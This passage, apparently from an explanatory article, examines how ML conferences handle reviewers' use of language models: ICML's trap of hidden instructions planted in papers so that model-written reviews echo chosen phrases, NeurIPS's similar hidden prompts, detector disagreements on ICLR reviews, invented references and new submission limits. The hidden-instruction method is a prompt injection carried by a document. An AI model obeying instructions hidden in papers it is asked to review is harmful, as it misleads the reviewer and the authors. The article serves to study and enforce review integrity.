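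The chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases is less than one in ten billion. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review by someone under Policy A. This calculation is a much firmer basis for punishment than a detector score, because it follows from how the organisers drew the phrases rather than how human a reviewer's prose sounds. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

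The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people. Of those people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected their 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 people who had used a model in more than half of their reviews.

The papers were rejected regardless of their quality, and the penalty also fell on co-authors who may have followed every rule. The organisers defend it on the grounds that these reviewers broke an agreement not to use a model. Penalising only the reviewer would have been fairer to the co-authors, but it would have given research groups less reason to care how their members review.

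Many more reviewers broke the rule than the trap caught. The trap failed whenever a reviewer rewrote the model's text or removed the instruction, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed the conference's reviewers anonymously afterwards. Among those under Policy A, 22.5% admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under Policy B reported at least one forbidden use. Many blamed their workload or weren't sure what was allowed.

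Kim and colleagues also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. The policy made almost no difference to scores or decisions, with acceptance rates of 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under Policy B were at least 5.5% longer, and the area chairs rated them very slightly better. These results might mean limited help from a model does little harm, but they don't show what would happen if reviewers stopped using models. Pangram classed only 52.2% of the Policy A reviews as human-written, against 37.0% under Policy B, so the experiment compared a ban with a set of limits when neither was well obeyed.

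NeurIPS hid instructions in its 2026 papers as well, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist, who said that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. Auer found the instructions after converting a PDF to a Word document, assumed the authors had planted them to win a better review, and initially rejected the paper. The organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise anyone, but reviewers who never asked might still have done so.

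The phrases at NeurIPS included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write unprompted. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four papers assigned to her. If every paper carried the same ordinary phrases, ICML's error-rate calculation wouldn't apply, and the organisers would need other evidence before punishing anyone.

### Machine-written reviews at ICLR

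ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can examine them. After a researcher offered a bounty for the analysis, Pangram ran its detector on the reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some sign of AI use, according to Plagiarism Today.

The 21% is much less certain than it looks. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a rival detector that compares the content of a review, as well as its style, with what models produce. On the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers, the two detectors disagreed sharply:

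| Classification | Pangram's method | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person, refined by a model | 32% | 61% |
| Written by a person | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true figures. Models probably worked on most of the reviews, based on the results from both detectors. The detectors' results differ on how many reviewers let a model judge the papers, which is the more serious accusation.

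Pangram's results mostly matched authors' suspicions that reviews they received were AI-written. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 58 reviews that authors had publicly called AI-written. Pangram classed 86.2% as fully AI-generated and 3.4% as fully human. However, Pangram and the authors may be reacting to the same habits of style, and authors complain mainly about blatant cases.

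The same paper compared how well human and AI reviews predicted ICLR's decisions. When one accepted paper was paired with one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Using all the reviews together raised this to 88%. The area chairs who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have discounted those that sounded like a chatbot, so the gap doesn't prove that the human reviewers judged better.

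ICLR used detectors only to find reviews that needed a closer look. Reviewers whose text contained false claims or invented references could then have their own submissions rejected. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses a model to disclose it and submit both the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Senior organisers can then compare the two. NeurIPS similarly demanded version histories from authors, but ICLR's requirement has the advantage that reviewers know about it beforehand.

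It doesn't seem to have worked well. When the 2027 reviews came out, Hullman found that about half the reviews of her own papers scored above 50% on Pangram. She argues that people treat mandatory disclosure as optional, and that conferences shouldn't give inexperienced reviewers a heavy load and then leave them to decide how to use AI. She thinks the conference should run tested AI tools itself to check proofs, statistics and code, and reviewers should judge whether the work matters. This would at least make one organisation responsible for knowing how often the tools are wrong.

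### Invented references

Unlike a suspicious style, a reference to a nonexistent paper is easy for anyone to check, and the author can hardly dispute the result. Hullman reports that an outside analysis found such references in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS for 2025, about 1.1% of those accepted.

ICLR treats an invented reference as a breach of its code of ethics and a ground for desk rejection, but the NeurIPS board told Fortune (2026) that such errors don't necessarily invalidate a paper. An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it for a formatted reference.

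The board is right that a garbled entry for a real paper is little evidence about the experiments. An entry for an invented paper is worse, especially if the authors relied on it for an argument, because nobody can have read that paper. Either way, someone failed to make a check that takes a minute. For a paper with a model-written dataset, this is a good reason to ask how carefully the same people checked the labels, though it isn't evidence that the labels are wrong.

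### Bans, names, limits and videos

Other remedies let people use models but are meant to hold them responsible for the result. For example, arXiv's one-year ban applies only to unchecked output, so it doesn't affect an author who used a model and corrected its mistakes.

LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears, has no peer review. In 2025 its moderators set a rule that authors could use a model to help write posts, but had to add substantial value of their own and leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. The moderators suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words, or an hour on a 3,000-word post. Nobody can enforce this, but it gives honest authors a clear idea of how much checking people expect.

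Publishing rejected papers with their authors' names takes the organisers very little effort. ICLR has always done this, and the interpretability workshop's chairs suggest that other venues do the same. They also raise the possibility of publishing detector scores beside the papers. That seems unwise while so little is known about how detectors score permitted editing, because a wrong score would stay attached to somebody's name. Shame also works best on people who expect a long career in the field, and many of the new authors may not expect one.

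*Submission policies for ICLR 2027* sets two limits that directly reduce the number of submissions. Nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, which will change little because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number the year before. The second limit, which will probably matter more, allows each person only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no such author. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of those and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate. The organisers admit that newcomers now have a reason to offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who did none of the work.

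TMLR, where single-author submissions had risen 13-fold in a year, counts each paper against an annual submission budget for every author on it. A single-author paper uses half of its author's budget, so someone who works alone can submit two a year. A paper with nine authors uses a ninth of each person's budget. Active reviewers and editors get twice the usual budget. The scheme discourages one person from producing many papers with an AI agent, but it also lets authors use less of their budget by adding names, and it restricts researchers who legitimately work alone.

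STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went furthest for 2027. Its organisers limited authors to five submissions, ended anonymous review and reserved the right to reject a badly explained paper at once. Each submission must also include a video in which an author explains the work.

A video takes reviewers much less time than one of Shah's conversations. It is also easier to fake, because an author can read out a model-written script and nobody can interrupt to ask what a symbol means.
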